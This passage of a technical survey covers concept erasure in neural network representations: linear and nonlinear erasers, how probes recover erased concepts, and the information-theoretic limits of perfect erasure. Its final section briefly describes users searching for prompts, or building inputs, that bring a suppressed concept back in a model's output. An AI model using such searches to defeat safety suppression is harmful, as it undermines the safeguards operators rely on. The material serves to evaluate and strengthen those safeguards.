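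The random control is also inconclusive. It removes as many dimensions as LEACE does, but a random direction may contain much less of the variation in X than the directions that separate nouns from verbs. A stricter control would change the vectors by the same amount as LEACE does at every layer, without removing part of speech. The paper recommends testing narrower concepts and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

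### Comparing erasure with known causal effects

A more direct test compares the effects of erasing a concept and changing it in the text. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic medical forum posts from an explicit causal model that links diseases to symptoms. They could therefore change one symptom, regenerate the post with everything else held fixed, and record how a disease classifier's prediction changed. They tested LEACE on four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, by erasing the symptom from each model's vectors and measuring how its prediction changed.

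LEACE measured individual effects poorly. Given two symptom changes to the same post, it ranked their effects correctly only 46 per cent of the time, no better than random ordering. The best alternative, which looks for a similar post with the other symptom value, ranked them correctly 75 per cent of the time, although that average also includes GPT-4o. LEACE was more useful for finding which symptoms matter overall, and for one classifier it identified two of the three most influential.

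Part of the gap may arise because changing a symptom replaces one value with another, whereas LEACE removes the linear signal for both. The model must then make a prediction from a vector that may not correspond to any real post.

*Inference Dynamics* (2026), which studies how image classifiers use visual cues, describes how a cue can still affect a classifier's decision even when a linear probe can barely detect it. The cue's influence may be encoded nonlinearly, be spread over other units, or have already entered later computation. The paper therefore measures separately whether a probe can detect the cue, how well the classifier performs its task, and how far its prediction remains from the one it would make without the cue.

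## Recovering an erased concept with nonlinear probes

LEACE gives every class the same mean, so a linear probe can recover little about the concept. A nonlinear probe can still use any other difference between the classes. The simplest is a difference in covariance, which is how the coordinates of X vary together.

The four clusters from the section on LEACE differ in this way. The covariance matrix is [[1, 1], [1, 1]] for the positive class and [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] for the negative one, so the matrices differ only in the sign of the off-diagonal term. That term is the average of x₁x₂, the product that determines Z.

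Giving the classes equal covariances as well would not stop a nonlinear probe from recovering the concept. Let X have three independent coordinates, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let Z = x₁x₂x₃. Both classes have mean zero and the same covariance matrix, but x₁x₂x₃ is always 1 in one class and −1 in the other. With ten coordinates and Z equal to the product of all ten, the classes have the same average for every product of up to nine coordinates, yet they still have no point in common.

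Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, prove that the LEACE guarantee extends to polynomial predictors. A polynomial predictor of degree N computes its scores as weighted sums of products of at most N coordinates. If each of these products has the same average in every class, no such predictor can beat the best constant predictor under any convex loss. The LEACE proof still applies because a polynomial in X is linear in these products, so its average score in a class depends only on their averages. The converse holds for the log loss. LEACE is the case N = 1, and N = 2 requires every class to have the same mean and covariance.

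Trained networks do carry concepts in their covariances. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained the image model DINOv2 to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using 2,066 pictures in which waterbirds always appeared in front of water and landbirds in front of land. After LEACE erased the background concept at layer 9, the original linear probe had an AUROC of 0.44 at that layer and a new linear probe 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. The class means were equal, but the class covariances still had different orientations.

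The later layers rebuilt the concept, so both linear probes worked again within two layers. Any use of the background helped the model fit the training labels, and Fel and colleagues show that training strengthens this kind of covariance signal if the eraser is refitted during training.

### How much probes recover from language models

Avitan and colleagues ran the broadest test. They took X from the middle layer of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and erased three concepts: gender in biographies, the safety of a reply, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For each of the 39 pairs of model and concept, they fitted the eraser on 7,200 examples, trained a new two-layer neural network to predict the concept from the edited vectors, and tested the network on 2,400 other examples.

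The table shows the probe's average accuracy in per cent. CovMatch is an extra step after LEACE. It subtracts one class's covariance matrix from the other's and projects out the two directions in which the matrices differ most.

| Concept | Majority guess | After LEACE | After LEACE and CovMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0 | 69.3 | 56.3 |
| Gender | 53.9 | 74.3 | 68.7 |
| Safety | 51.0 | 73.2 | 62.5 |

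Removing two more directions eliminates almost all the leakage for sycophancy, about half for safety and about a quarter for gender. The rest could come from smaller differences in covariance or from higher-order structure.

LEACE alone brought the probe to chance in five of the 39 settings, four for sycophancy and one for gender. The paper describes sycophancy as solved by linear erasure, which is fair for INLP but not for LEACE alone. INLP removes more directions than LEACE and left the probe within about a point of the majority guess on most models. On Mistral-7B, the probe still detected sycophancy with 92.0 per cent accuracy after LEACE, compared with 55.1 per cent for the majority guess.

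The one gender result, from Gemma-3-12B, is almost certainly a failure of the probe. Probe accuracy was 53.9 per cent after LEACE, exactly what always guessing the majority class would achieve, but 60.6 per cent after LEACE and CovMatch. CovMatch only removes dimensions from LEACE's output, so any information the second probe used was also available to the first.

### Equalising the covariances

CovMatch can remove more than necessary. In the four clusters, the difference between the covariance matrices is [[0, 2], [2, 0]]. Its eigenvectors are (1,1) and (1,−1), and projecting out both leaves nothing. Deleting x₂ alone would have been enough, because x₁ is equally often 1 and −1 in each class. For vectors with thousands of coordinates, losing two dimensions usually matters little.

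Quadratic LEACE (QLEACE) equalises the class means and covariances with the smallest possible mean squared change. Quirke and Belrose derive it from optimal transport theory, and it applies a different affine map to each class. Suppose X is a single number with mean zero in both classes and a standard deviation of 1 in one class and 3 in the other. If the classes are equally common, QLEACE doubles the values in the first class and multiplies those in the second by two-thirds, so that both have a standard deviation of 2.

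Like the eraser that shifts each class mean by its own amount, QLEACE needs each input's label and can encode that label in the data. If both classes ranged from −10 to 10 before erasure, the first now extends to 20 and the second only to 6.7, so a value of 15 must come from the first class. A neural network can use this difference in range to predict the class, although no quadratic predictor can.

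To test whether networks exploit it, Quirke and Belrose trained image classifiers from scratch on edited pictures. X is the picture and Z is the class the network must learn, so a good eraser should make learning harder. They measured difficulty by the area under the learning curve, which is larger when a network needs more examples to reach a low loss. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with normalised pixel values.

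| Network | Unedited | LEACE | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain feed-forward network | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
| LeNet, a small convolutional network | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
| Swin V2, a vision transformer | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |
| ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |

LEACE made learning harder for every network. QLEACE had a much larger effect on the two simplest networks, but ConvNeXt V2 learned the classes far more easily from the QLEACE pictures than from the originals, which the paper calls backfiring. On CIFAR-10, the loss of both modern networks stayed high for about 16 passes through the data, then fell abruptly and ended lower than on unedited pictures. Someone who stopped training a probe after ten passes would have concluded that QLEACE had worked well. On another dataset, CIFARNet, feed-forward networks with two or three layers also learned from the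 injected information, so using it doesn't always require a sophisticated network.

A variant called ALF-QLEACE applies the same projection to every class and so cannot inject labels, but it leaves some covariance differences in place. Although it applies LEACE first, most networks learned more easily from its output than from that of LEACE alone. Quirke and Belrose suspect that removing directions of very high variance helps training in general. They advise caution with all the quadratic erasers they tested.

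### Kernels and density matching

Another approach is to compute nonlinear features of X and then erase the concept linearly from them. A kernel is a function κ(x, y) that equals the inner product of the feature vectors Φ(x) and Φ(y). It makes this approach practical because a program can use it to work with the features without listing them. For a polynomial kernel of degree 2, the features include the squares and products of the coordinates.

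*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) uses the RLACE game to remove one direction from such features, then uses a neural network to look for an ordinary vector whose features match the erased ones. The last step can fail because such a vector may not exist. In the four-cluster example, erasing the feature x₁x₂ while keeping the others would require coordinates that each square to 1 but multiply to 0, which is impossible.

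They erased gender from word embeddings, where classifiers with any of the kernels had originally predicted it with over 99 per cent accuracy. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier with the same kernel and settings averaged 59 per cent, but one with different polynomial settings reached 98 per cent. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97 per cent whichever of the seven kernels or kernel combinations they used for the erasure. Each kernel and choice of settings defines different features, so a concept erased from one set of features may still be easy to predict from another.

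Ravfogel and colleagues also tested for biased word associations by measuring whether men's names are closer than women's names to words for scientific fields. The bias score fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 with every kernel, including the linear one, so by this measure nonlinear erasure worked no better than linear erasure.

A Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features, and two distributions with the same average features under this kernel are identical. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) uses this fact in its eraser, LEOPARD. LEOPARD learns an orthogonal projection that keeps a chosen number of dimensions and minimizes the distance between the classes' average features, which the paper calls density matching. For the four clusters, keeping only x₁ would make this distance zero.

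Erasing a concept from real data requires giving up much more information. The table shows how well neural networks predict gender and profession from BERT's vectors for short biographies. LEACE runs before LEOPARD here because density matching alone does not easily remove strong linear signals.

| Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
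| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Majority guess | 53.5% | 33.5% |

LEOPARD removed 618 dimensions and lowered profession accuracy by 14.5 points to bring gender accuracy within 2.4 points of always guessing the majority gender. Leakage may still be higher than the table shows, because the probes were standard scikit-learn neural networks. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* says that the library's usual probe, with one hidden layer of 100 units, underestimates leakage. The paper uses probes with five hidden layers and reports the best of three training runs.

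### How MANCE works

MANCE does not commit to one set of features in advance, because it keeps retraining the neural network that guides its edits. The edits follow from an assumption about geometry: the vectors that a model computes for natural inputs occupy a thin, curved region of the space, a manifold, and moving a vector off it damages other information. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a new probe on the edited vectors. MANCE does this every eight rounds.
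2. For each vector, find its nearest neighbours among the original, unedited vectors, and the directions in which those neighbours vary most.
3. Compute the direction in which the probe's prediction changes fastest. Keep only the part that lies along the neighbours' directions, with more weight on those that vary more.
4. Move the vector along the result by at most a tenth of its average distance to the neighbours.

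MANCE repeats steps 2 to 4 for 60 rounds. MANCE+ applies LEACE first, and MANCE++ applies LEACE and CovMatch.

If u is the direction from step 3, scaled to length 1, the edit replaces x with x − λ(x·u)u. The paper describes this as reducing the part of x that lies along u, which is true only if λ is between 0 and 2. The average λ in the language-model experiments was 29.31, which reverses the sign of that part and makes it 28 times as long. Only the distance limit in step 4 keeps the edit small. In practice, MANCE seems to take many short steps away from what the probe detects, rather than remove a component.

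### Leakage and coverage

Avitan and colleagues also limit how much an eraser may harm a control task, which for gender is predicting the person's profession. The table shows average leakage, in percentage points above the majority guess, for edits that lower control accuracy by at most 3 points. An eraser counts as reaching chance if the probe's accuracy is within half a point of the majority guess.

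| Eraser | Average leakage | Settings covered, of 39 | Settings at chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 39 | 5 |
| INLP | 13.8 | 39 | 7 |
| LEACE and CovMatch | 8.9 | 38 | 16 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 | 39 | 13 |
| MANCE | 2.0 | 39 | 20 |
| MANCE+ | 1.0 | 39 | 25 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 37 | 32 |

Obliviator is an earlier nonlinear eraser that reduces the statistical dependence between r(X) and Z, and the next section explains it.

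A method covers a setting if at least one of its edits stays within the damage limit, and the average leakage includes only covered settings. An eraser that does too much damage in the hardest settings looks better because they are excluded from its average. The 0.0 average for MANCE++ excludes two of the 39 settings. If each had leaked 20 points, its average over all 39 would be 1.0, the same as for MANCE+. With a damage limit of 1 point instead of 3, MANCE++ covers only 33 settings and leaks 1.6 points on average, while MANCE+ covers 38 and leaks 1.4.

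The paper's average leakage for Obliviator depends on which settings are included. Obliviator leaks 4.0 points on average across all 39 settings in the main comparison, but 0.0 across 13 settings in another table, which shows the effect of applying MANCE after other erasers. Obliviator also reaches chance in 13 settings in the main comparison, so the second average appears to omit the settings where it failed to erase the concept.

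On photographs, taking coverage into account can reverse the methods' ranking. The researchers erased each of 40 facial attributes from the vectors of the image model CLIP, using the five attributes most correlated with it as controls. With the 3-point limit, Obliviator had lower average leakage than MANCE++ (0.0 versus 2.6), but it covered only 15 attributes, while MANCE++ covered 34 and reached chance on 28 of them.

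The comparison also favours iterative methods. MANCE produces a new version of the vectors in every round, and the paper reports the one with the least leakage within the damage limit, apparently selected using the same test examples as the final score. LEACE produces only one version. This selection could explain a gap of one point, but not a gap of 18. One point is also roughly the sampling error of an accuracy measured on 2,400 examples.

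The manifold constraint's contribution is less clear. In a control experiment without that constraint, the edits leaked 9.8 points on the 30 settings they covered. However, this version also replaced the distance limit with one fixed λ, so some vectors may have moved much further than they would under MANCE. Either change could have caused the extra leakage.

### Information a model does not use

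A common objection to probe evidence is that a probe may find information that the model does not use. Fel and colleagues showed this with the bird pictures. They penalised the network during training whenever its output was sensitive to a change in X along the background direction, instead of erasing the background. In tests with both kinds of background, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 51.6 per cent to at least 93. With some versions of the penalty, the original linear probe could still detect the background almost perfectly, so the network still encoded the background even though it had largely stopped relying on it.

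This objection matters if the operator is worried about the network's own decisions. The probe's high score here is then a false alarm, and testing the decisions directly is more informative. The objection doesn't matter if the operator shares the vectors, because the recipient can use whatever a probe can find, whether or not the original network used it.

### What a failed probe leaves open

Conversely, a probe can miss information that is there. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* measures this for MiMiC, an affine edit that matches the mean and covariance of a language model's vectors for toxic text to those for non-toxic text. New nonlinear probes trained on the edited vectors detected toxicity with 71.3 per cent accuracy. The edit is invertible, and new probes trained after it was undone reached 84.9 per cent. An invertible map preserves all the information in the vectors,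 so the first probes fell at least 13.6 points short of the accuracy that the edited vectors allowed.

The near-zero leakage of MANCE++ is open to the same doubt. The probe that measured it had 128 hidden units and trained for at most 200 steps, so it was weaker than the probe that guided the edits, which had 512 units and trained for 800 steps. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their scores come from one kind of probe and do not guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable.

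Trying several kinds of probe and keeping the highest score makes a tester less likely to miss remaining information about the concept, but an attacker with more labelled examples or longer training might still find it.

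## Full statistical independence and what it costs

A failed probe rules out one reader. To rule out every reader, r(X) must have the same distribution for every value of the concept:

P(r(X) = v | Z = k) = P(r(X) = v) for every v and k

Full statistical independence means that the representation r(X) carries no information about the concept Z, or I(r(X);Z) = 0. Someone who sees only r(X) can't use it to predict Z, however much data or computing power they have. Someone who also knows the task label may still learn more about Z from r(X), because the two can be dependent given the label.

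A constant eraser meets this condition but keeps nothing, so the question is how much of X can survive.

### An upper limit on what survives

The chain rule splits the information that r(X) carries about the pair (X, Z) in two ways:

I(r(X); X, Z) = I(r(X);X) + I(r(X);Z|X)

I(r(X); X, Z) = I(r(X);Z) + I(r(X);X|Z)

The last term of the first line is zero, because the eraser works from X alone and any random choices it makes have nothing to do with Z. Independence makes the first term of the second line zero. What remains is

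I(r(X);X) = I(r(X);X|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|r(X),Z) ≤ H(X|Z)

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* uses this argument to bound how much information about X any perfect eraser can keep. The limit is H(X|Z), and an eraser reaches it exactly when r(X) and Z together determine X. Since H(X|Z) = H(X) − I(X;Z), the eraser must lose at least as many bits as X contained about the concept.

Let X be one of eight equally likely values, written as three binary digits, and let Z be the first digit. Then H(X) is 3 bits and H(X|Z) is 2 bits. An eraser that drops the first digit keeps the other two, so it loses one bit. The loss is the same in the previous section's three-coordinate example, where Z = x₁x₂x₃. LEACE would change nothing there, but deleting any one coordinate leaves two that are independent of Z.

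Making r(X) independent of a balanced two-valued concept may remove only one bit of information, but facts about individuals can require removing more. In the earlier example of 108 fictional people with invented birth cities, suppose that each of the twelve cities has nine people. A vector that identifies the person contains log₂ 108, or 6.75, bits. If r(X) is independent of birth city, it can keep at most log₂ 9, or 3.17, of those bits. Every value of r(X) must be equally likely for all twelve cities, so r(X) always leaves at least twelve candidates for who the person is.

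The same argument with Y in place of X gives I(r(X);Y) ≤ H(Y|Z). If the task label Y is associated with the concept Z, no predictor can recover Y perfectly from an r(X) that is independent of Z, because a perfect prediction would contain Y's information about Z.

### Groups that do not match

For some data, no deterministic eraser can reach the limit. Suppose the concept Z has two equally common values. With the first value, X is a₁ or a₂ with equal probability, and with the second, X is b₁, b₂ or b₃ with equal probability. The limit H(X|Z) is ½ · 1 + ½ · log₂ 3, or about 1.29 bits.

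A deterministic eraser sends each input to one output, so any given output has a probability of 0, ½ or 1 in the first group and 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1 in the second. Independence requires the two probabilities to be equal, so both must be 0 or both must be 1. To achieve independence, the eraser must therefore send every input to the same output, which removes all information about the input.

A randomized eraser can keep all 1.29 bits. Each row of the table gives the probabilities of four outputs for one input.

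| Input | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| b₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b₂ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| b₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In both groups the four outputs have probabilities 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the output is independent of Z. Anyone who knows the group can work out the input from the output, so the eraser reaches the limit.

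This works for any finite set of values, provided that no value of X occurs in more than one group. *On the Privacy-Utility Trade-off With and Without Direct Access* (2022) states the relevant result, the functional representation lemma, which guarantees a variable U that is independent of Z and that, together with Z, determines X. If X reveals the group, an eraser given only X can generate U with the right probabilities.

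When groups overlap, far less information may survive than the limit allows. Suppose X and Z each take two equally common values and agree 51 per cent of the time. The limit is then 0.9997 bits, but *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy* (2015) proves that with such binary data, an output independent of Z can contain no information about X. The probability of an output in each group is a weighted average of its probabilities for the two values of X, with weights of 51 and 49 per cent in one group and the reverse in the other. Independence requires the two averages to be equal, which happens only if the output is equally likely for both values of X and so does not depend on X.

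If X has more possible values than Z, there is always a non-constant eraser whose output is independent of Z, though the eraser may have to be random and may keep very little of X. *Extended Functional Representation Lemma* (2024) explains that, for a known finite distribution, finding the best eraser is a linear program, an optimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints.

### The privacy funnel

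An operator who accepts some leakage can keep more. The privacy funnel is the smallest leakage I(r(X);Z) that any eraser can achieve while keeping at least u bits about X. *Fundamental Limits* quotes these bounds on it:

max(0, u − H(X|Z)) ≤ smallest leakage ≤ u · I(X;Z)/H(X)

The lower bound follows from the chain rule. The upper bound comes from an eraser that reveals X with probability u/H(X) and otherwise returns a blank. This eraser keeps u bits about X, and its leakage is (u/H(X)) · I(X;Z).

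In the three-digit example, an eraser that keeps 2.5 bits leaks between 0.5 and 0.83 bits. *Fundamental Limits* describes the upper line (0.83 bits here) as the minimum leakage, but an eraser that drops the first digit half the time leaks exactly 0.5 bits.

### Perfect erasure functions

The paper also constructs erasers with zero leakage, which it calls perfect erasure functions. It assumes that X takes finitely many values, that no value occurs in two concept groups, and that whoever builds the eraser knows the probability of every value in each group.

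If every group has the same list of probabilities, perhaps in a different order, the eraser maps each group one-to-one onto a shared set of outputs, matching values of equal probability across groups. This reaches the limit H(X|Z). For other data, the method fixes one output distribution for all the groups, then searches for the random map from each group to that distribution that preserves the most information. Finding the best map is NP-hard, but a greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits of the optimum.

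The paper concludes that groups with different lists of probabilities cannot reach the limit. Its proof covers only deterministic erasers, and the table above gives a random eraser that does reach the limit for such groups. This affects the paper's method, because its main candidates for the output distribution are the groups' own distributions. In the example with two and three values, the better of these candidates keeps 1.13 bits, compared with 1.29 for the four-output eraser. A numerical search adds one more candidate, which is not guaranteed to be the best.

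On synthetic data, where the distributions were known, the method reached the limit for matching groups. With unequal groups, it still erased the concept but kept less than the limit allows. The researchers then erased gender from word embeddings and religion from 3,072-dimensional OpenAI embeddings of online comments. Leakage was lower than with the other erasers they tested, and utility was similar to that of the nonlinear ones. But they had to estimate these distributions from samples, so the proof no longer applies. They also measured leakage with scikit-learn's default neural network, which the previous section described as too weak a probe.

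Even when the distribution is known, the limit applies to the number of bits kept about X, regardless of whether they are useful. Suppose women and men are equally common and X records only gender and profession. Among the women, 70 per cent are nurses and 30 per cent are surgeons, and among the men it is the reverse. A perfect erasure function has to give female nurses the same output as male surgeons, and female surgeons the same output as male nurses. This keeps 0.88 bits, the most possible, but the output shows only whether someone has the more common profession for their gender. Half the people with each output are nurses, so the output alone tells a reader nothing about profession. A reader who already knows someone's profession, however, can use the output to work out their gender exactly.

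A random eraser that keeps less information about X can be more useful. Suppose it returns "nurse" for every male nurse and for three in seven female nurses, and "other" for everyone else. The probability of "nurse" is then 30 per cent for both genders, so the output is independent of gender. This eraser keeps only 0.54 bits about X, but 0.40 of them are about the profession.

### A dependence measure that samples can estimate

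Nobody knows the distribution of real representations, so training an eraser on examples requires a measure of dependence that can be estimated from them and reduced. Several recent methods use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC).

HSIC measures how strongly functions of r(X) vary together with functions of Z. One kernel for r(X) and one for Z determine which functions are available, and every function is scaled to the same size. HSIC is computed by taking the pair of functions with the largest covariance, then the pair with the largest covariance among functions orthogonal to those already chosen, and so on, and adding up the squared covariances. With linear kernels, HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between the coordinates of r(X) and the concept labels, which is zero exactly when r(X) is linearly guarded. With a "characteristic" kernel, such as the Gaussian, HSIC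 is zero only if r(X) and Z are independent.

For n examples, the usual estimate is

HSIC = trace(KHLH)/n²

K holds the kernel's value for every pair of representations, L holds the value for every pair of labels, and multiplying by H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ subtracts the averages.

In the four clusters, where Z is the sign of x₁x₂, HSIC is 0 with a linear kernel. HSIC is 0.05 with the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/4) and a label kernel that is 1 for equal labels and 0 otherwise, so the Gaussian kernel lets HSIC detect the dependence that LEACE leaves behind.

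HSIC can be small even when much of the information remains. Dividing every coordinate by ten loses no information, because multiplying by ten reverses it, but it reduces this HSIC about 4,000-fold. An eraser could therefore lower HSIC just by shrinking its outputs. HSIC can also be small when Z depends on the coordinates in a complex way. In the previous section's example, where Z is the product of ten coordinates, HSIC with the same kernel is only 0.000005, which is smaller than the random variation in an estimate from 5,000 examples.

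### Obliviator

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, build an eraser around HSIC. Unlike the earlier kernel methods, which rely on one fixed set of features, Obliviator tries to produce a vector from which no further nonlinear function can extract the concept. This puts one nonlinear map inside another, and the resulting problem has no formula for its solution. Each round has two steps:

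1. Train a neural network to reduce the HSIC between its output and Z while increasing the HSIC between its output and the original X, the vectors that entered this round, and the task label Y if available.
2. Find functions of the output that covary as much as possible with X, the round's input and Y, but not at all with Z. Their values become the input to the next round.

The second step makes the surviving task information easier for the next network to find. Akbari and colleagues include X in the objective even when they have Y, because a weak trace of the task may be easier to see in its covariance with X. Running several rounds also lets them track task accuracy as leakage falls.

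They tested three datasets: the biographies, with gender as the concept, and two collections of tweets, with dialect as a proxy for race. With BERT's original vectors and no task labels, the best earlier method on each dataset left the probe's accuracy 8 to 12 percentage points above the accuracy of always guessing the majority class, while Obliviator brought it close to that level.

The drop in profession accuracy varied between language models. With DeepSeek's vectors, it was only mild when the erasure method had access to the profession labels. Akbari and colleagues infer that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and not necessarily a real-world link between the concept and profession. This can be only partly right, because the limit I(r(X);Y) ≤ H(Y|Z) applies to every model.

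The limit could also explain one of their findings. When they drew 80 per cent of the happy tweets from one dialect group and 80 per cent of the sad tweets from the other, erasure reduced sentiment accuracy more than without this skew. They attribute this to a biased estimate of HSIC. But if happy and sad tweets are equally common, the skew lowers H(Y|Z) from 1 bit to 0.72, so erasure would reduce accuracy more even with a perfect estimate.

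According to the paper, pushing HSIC to zero should fully erase the concept. But training only makes an estimate of HSIC small, and the method assumes that any dependence between r(X) and Z is smooth. The paper explains that without this assumption, a sufficiently complex function could fit an apparent relationship in a finite sample even when the two are independent.

### Rebuilding X with the concept supplied

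*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, from October 2026, uses HSIC only to remove the concept. To preserve everything else, it trains a conditional autoencoder. An encoder e turns X into r(X) = e(X), and a decoder d tries to rebuild X from r(X) and the true value of Z. The loss is

average of ‖X − d(r(X), Z)‖² + λ · HSIC(r(X), Z)

Because the decoder receives Z separately, r(X) does not need to contain it. The paper also scales r(X) to a fixed length before computing HSIC, so the encoder cannot reduce the penalty by shrinking its output.

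The first term follows from the equation behind the utility limit. For an independent r(X),

I(r(X);X) = H(X|Z) − H(X|r(X),Z)

The data fix H(X|Z), so keeping the most information about X means minimising the uncertainty that remains about X once r(X) and Z are known. Obliviator has a different goal, which is to maximise the HSIC between r(X) and X. Rescaling r(X) changes HSIC but not mutual information, and the paper uses this to construct pairs of variables with equal HSIC but different mutual information.

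The main theorem applies to discrete data and an ideal autoencoder. If the decoder reconstructs X perfectly from r(X) and Z, and r(X) is independent of Z, then I(r(X);X) = H(X|Z), which is the most information about X that any representation independent of Z can keep. This follows because perfect reconstruction makes H(X|r(X),Z) zero.

The table compares how accurately profession can be predicted from the biographies at similar levels of gender leakage. Always guessing the majority gender is correct 53.7 per cent of the time. The figures are approximate. Obliviator's range covers its versions with and without profession labels, and the autoencoder never uses those labels.

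| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession, autoencoder | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The autoencoder preserves considerably more task performance in every row, although about nine points of leakage remain for Llama. For each method, the paper reports the best trade-off from five training runs, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

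### How far training falls short of the theorem

The theorem applies to an autoencoder that has met two conditions, and the paper states that training is not guaranteed to meet them. The paper also tests independence directly by computing the HSIC between r(X) and Z on new data from the tweets and comparing it with the values obtained after shuffling the labels. It repeats this test on 20 separate subsamples, with a threshold that independent data would exceed about once in 20 tries.

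| Tweets, BERT vectors | 1,000 examples | 2,000 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, either dataset | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Erased, predicting mentions | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Erased, predicting sentiment | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Each entry counts the subsamples in which the test rejected independence. Erasure made the dependence much weaker, reducing HSIC by a factor of at least 67. But r(X) still depends on the concept, and someone with 5,000 labelled examples can often detect the remaining dependence.

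The paper guarantees that if the reconstruction error is small, the encoder lost little of the information other than Z, provided that large changes in that information cannot produce only small changes in X. For erasure, it gives no corresponding limit on how much a reader can recover about Z when HSIC is small.

### Whether everything else is independent of the concept

The paper assumes that X = f(U, Z), where Z is the concept and U is everything else, that U and Z are independent, and that X determines both. It describes this as an idealisation. If U contains information about Z, no eraser can preserve all of U and remove Z completely.

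For finite data, the premise holds exactly when every group has the same list of probabilities, which is also the condition for a deterministic perfect erasure function to exist. In the example with two and three values, no such U exists, so perfect reconstruction and independence cannot both hold.

Even where a suitable U exists, it may not be what the operator wants to preserve. The nurses and surgeons satisfy the premise if U records whether each person has the more common profession for their gender. The paper proves that if no two values of U are equally likely, an ideal decoder can also change the concept by decoding r(X) with a different value of Z. That condition holds here, so changing the gender of a female nurse would produce a male surgeon.

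Trained autoencoders appear to avoid this. After the decoder changed the gender in BERT's vectors for women's biographies, a fixed gender classifier classified 99.9 per cent of them as men's, and a fixed profession classifier was still 78.2 per cent accurate. Neural networks tend to give similar inputs similar codes, which is probably why a nurse's biography is still recognisable as a nurse's after the change, but the theorem does not require them to.

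A simulation in the paper tests what happens as the premise fails. U consists of three random numbers, and a four-valued concept is gradually tied to the first until that number determines the concept. A neural probe's accuracy at predicting the concept stayed at chance throughout. As theory predicts, the autoencoder lost more and more of the first number, which overlapped with the concept, and kept the other two almost perfectly. Changing the concept also became less accurate. The mean squared error relative to the true altered vector rose from 0.011 to 0.206, although a classifier assigned every altered vector the new concept value.

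### The conjecture that general erasure is intractable

Three years earlier, *LEACE* had conjectured that no tractable method can, in general, prevent nonlinear predictors from recovering a concept without destroying much of X, unless the eraser's designer knows in detail how the data were generated. The paper gives an argument but no proof.

The argument is that erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as extracting it, and extraction can be as hard as breaking a cipher. Suppose some process encrypts the concept Z and mixes the result with useful content in X. Without the key, the encrypted part looks like random noise, so labelled examples give an eraser no practical way to find it. The eraser can either leave the encrypted part in place, where anyone with the key can recover Z, or discard everything that might contain it, including the useful content. Someone who knows how the data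 was generated can avoid this problem by removing the step that added Z.

Erasing a concept is sometimes easier than extracting it. In the example with ten coordinates, deleting any one of them removes Z without computing the product and leaves the other nine bits intact. But choosing this edit with confidence requires knowing that Z is the product of all ten, which fits the conjecture's exception.

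The argument also depends on who is trying to recover the concept. If nobody can break the cipher, leaving the encrypted copy of Z in place violates independence but doesn't help anyone recover the concept.

None of the newer methods refutes the conjecture. Perfect erasure functions need the full distribution of X in each group, which is the kind of knowledge the conjecture allows for. Obliviator assumes smooth dependence, which encryption does not produce. The conditional autoencoder's theorem describes the best possible result but doesn't show that an efficient procedure can find it, and the tests on tweets detected remaining dependence.

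The experiments suggest that the worst case describes ordinary language models poorly. They are not trained to hide gender or dialect, and probes extract both easily, so an eraser has a signal to work with. That could change if developers made erasure part of training. *LEACE* raises the possibility that a network trained this way would learn to encode the concept entirely nonlinearly. The bird experiment in the previous section showed a mild form of this, in which training with a repeatedly refitted linear eraser strengthened the signal in the covariances.

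## Searching for prompts that bring a concept back

Even statistical independence, the strongest condition in the previous section, holds only for inputs drawn from a particular distribution. Users choose their own inputs and can keep trying new ones until the concept returns.

### Average-case and worst-case guarantees

Let s(p) be the probability that a model's reply to prompt p expresses the concept. An ordinary test of output suppression runs a fixed set of prompts to estimate the average of s(p) over prompts of that kind. A worst-case guarantee would limit the maximum of s(p) over all prompts. If one prompt in a thousand always brings the concept back and the others never do, the average is only 0.1 per cent, but the maximum is 100 per cent, and anyone who finds that prompt can use it repeatedly.

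Linear guardedness is also an average-case guarantee, because it requires only that the class means be equal. The two-dimensional eraser from the section on LEACE maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂/2, x₂), and it works because x₂ has the same mean in both classes. Suppose someone submits inputs for which x₂ is 1 in the first class and −1 in the second. The erased vectors are (½, 1) and (−½, −1), and a linear classifier separates them perfectly. More labelled data would reduce the estimation error that He and colleagues describe, but it would not prevent this failure, because the new inputs come from a different distribution.

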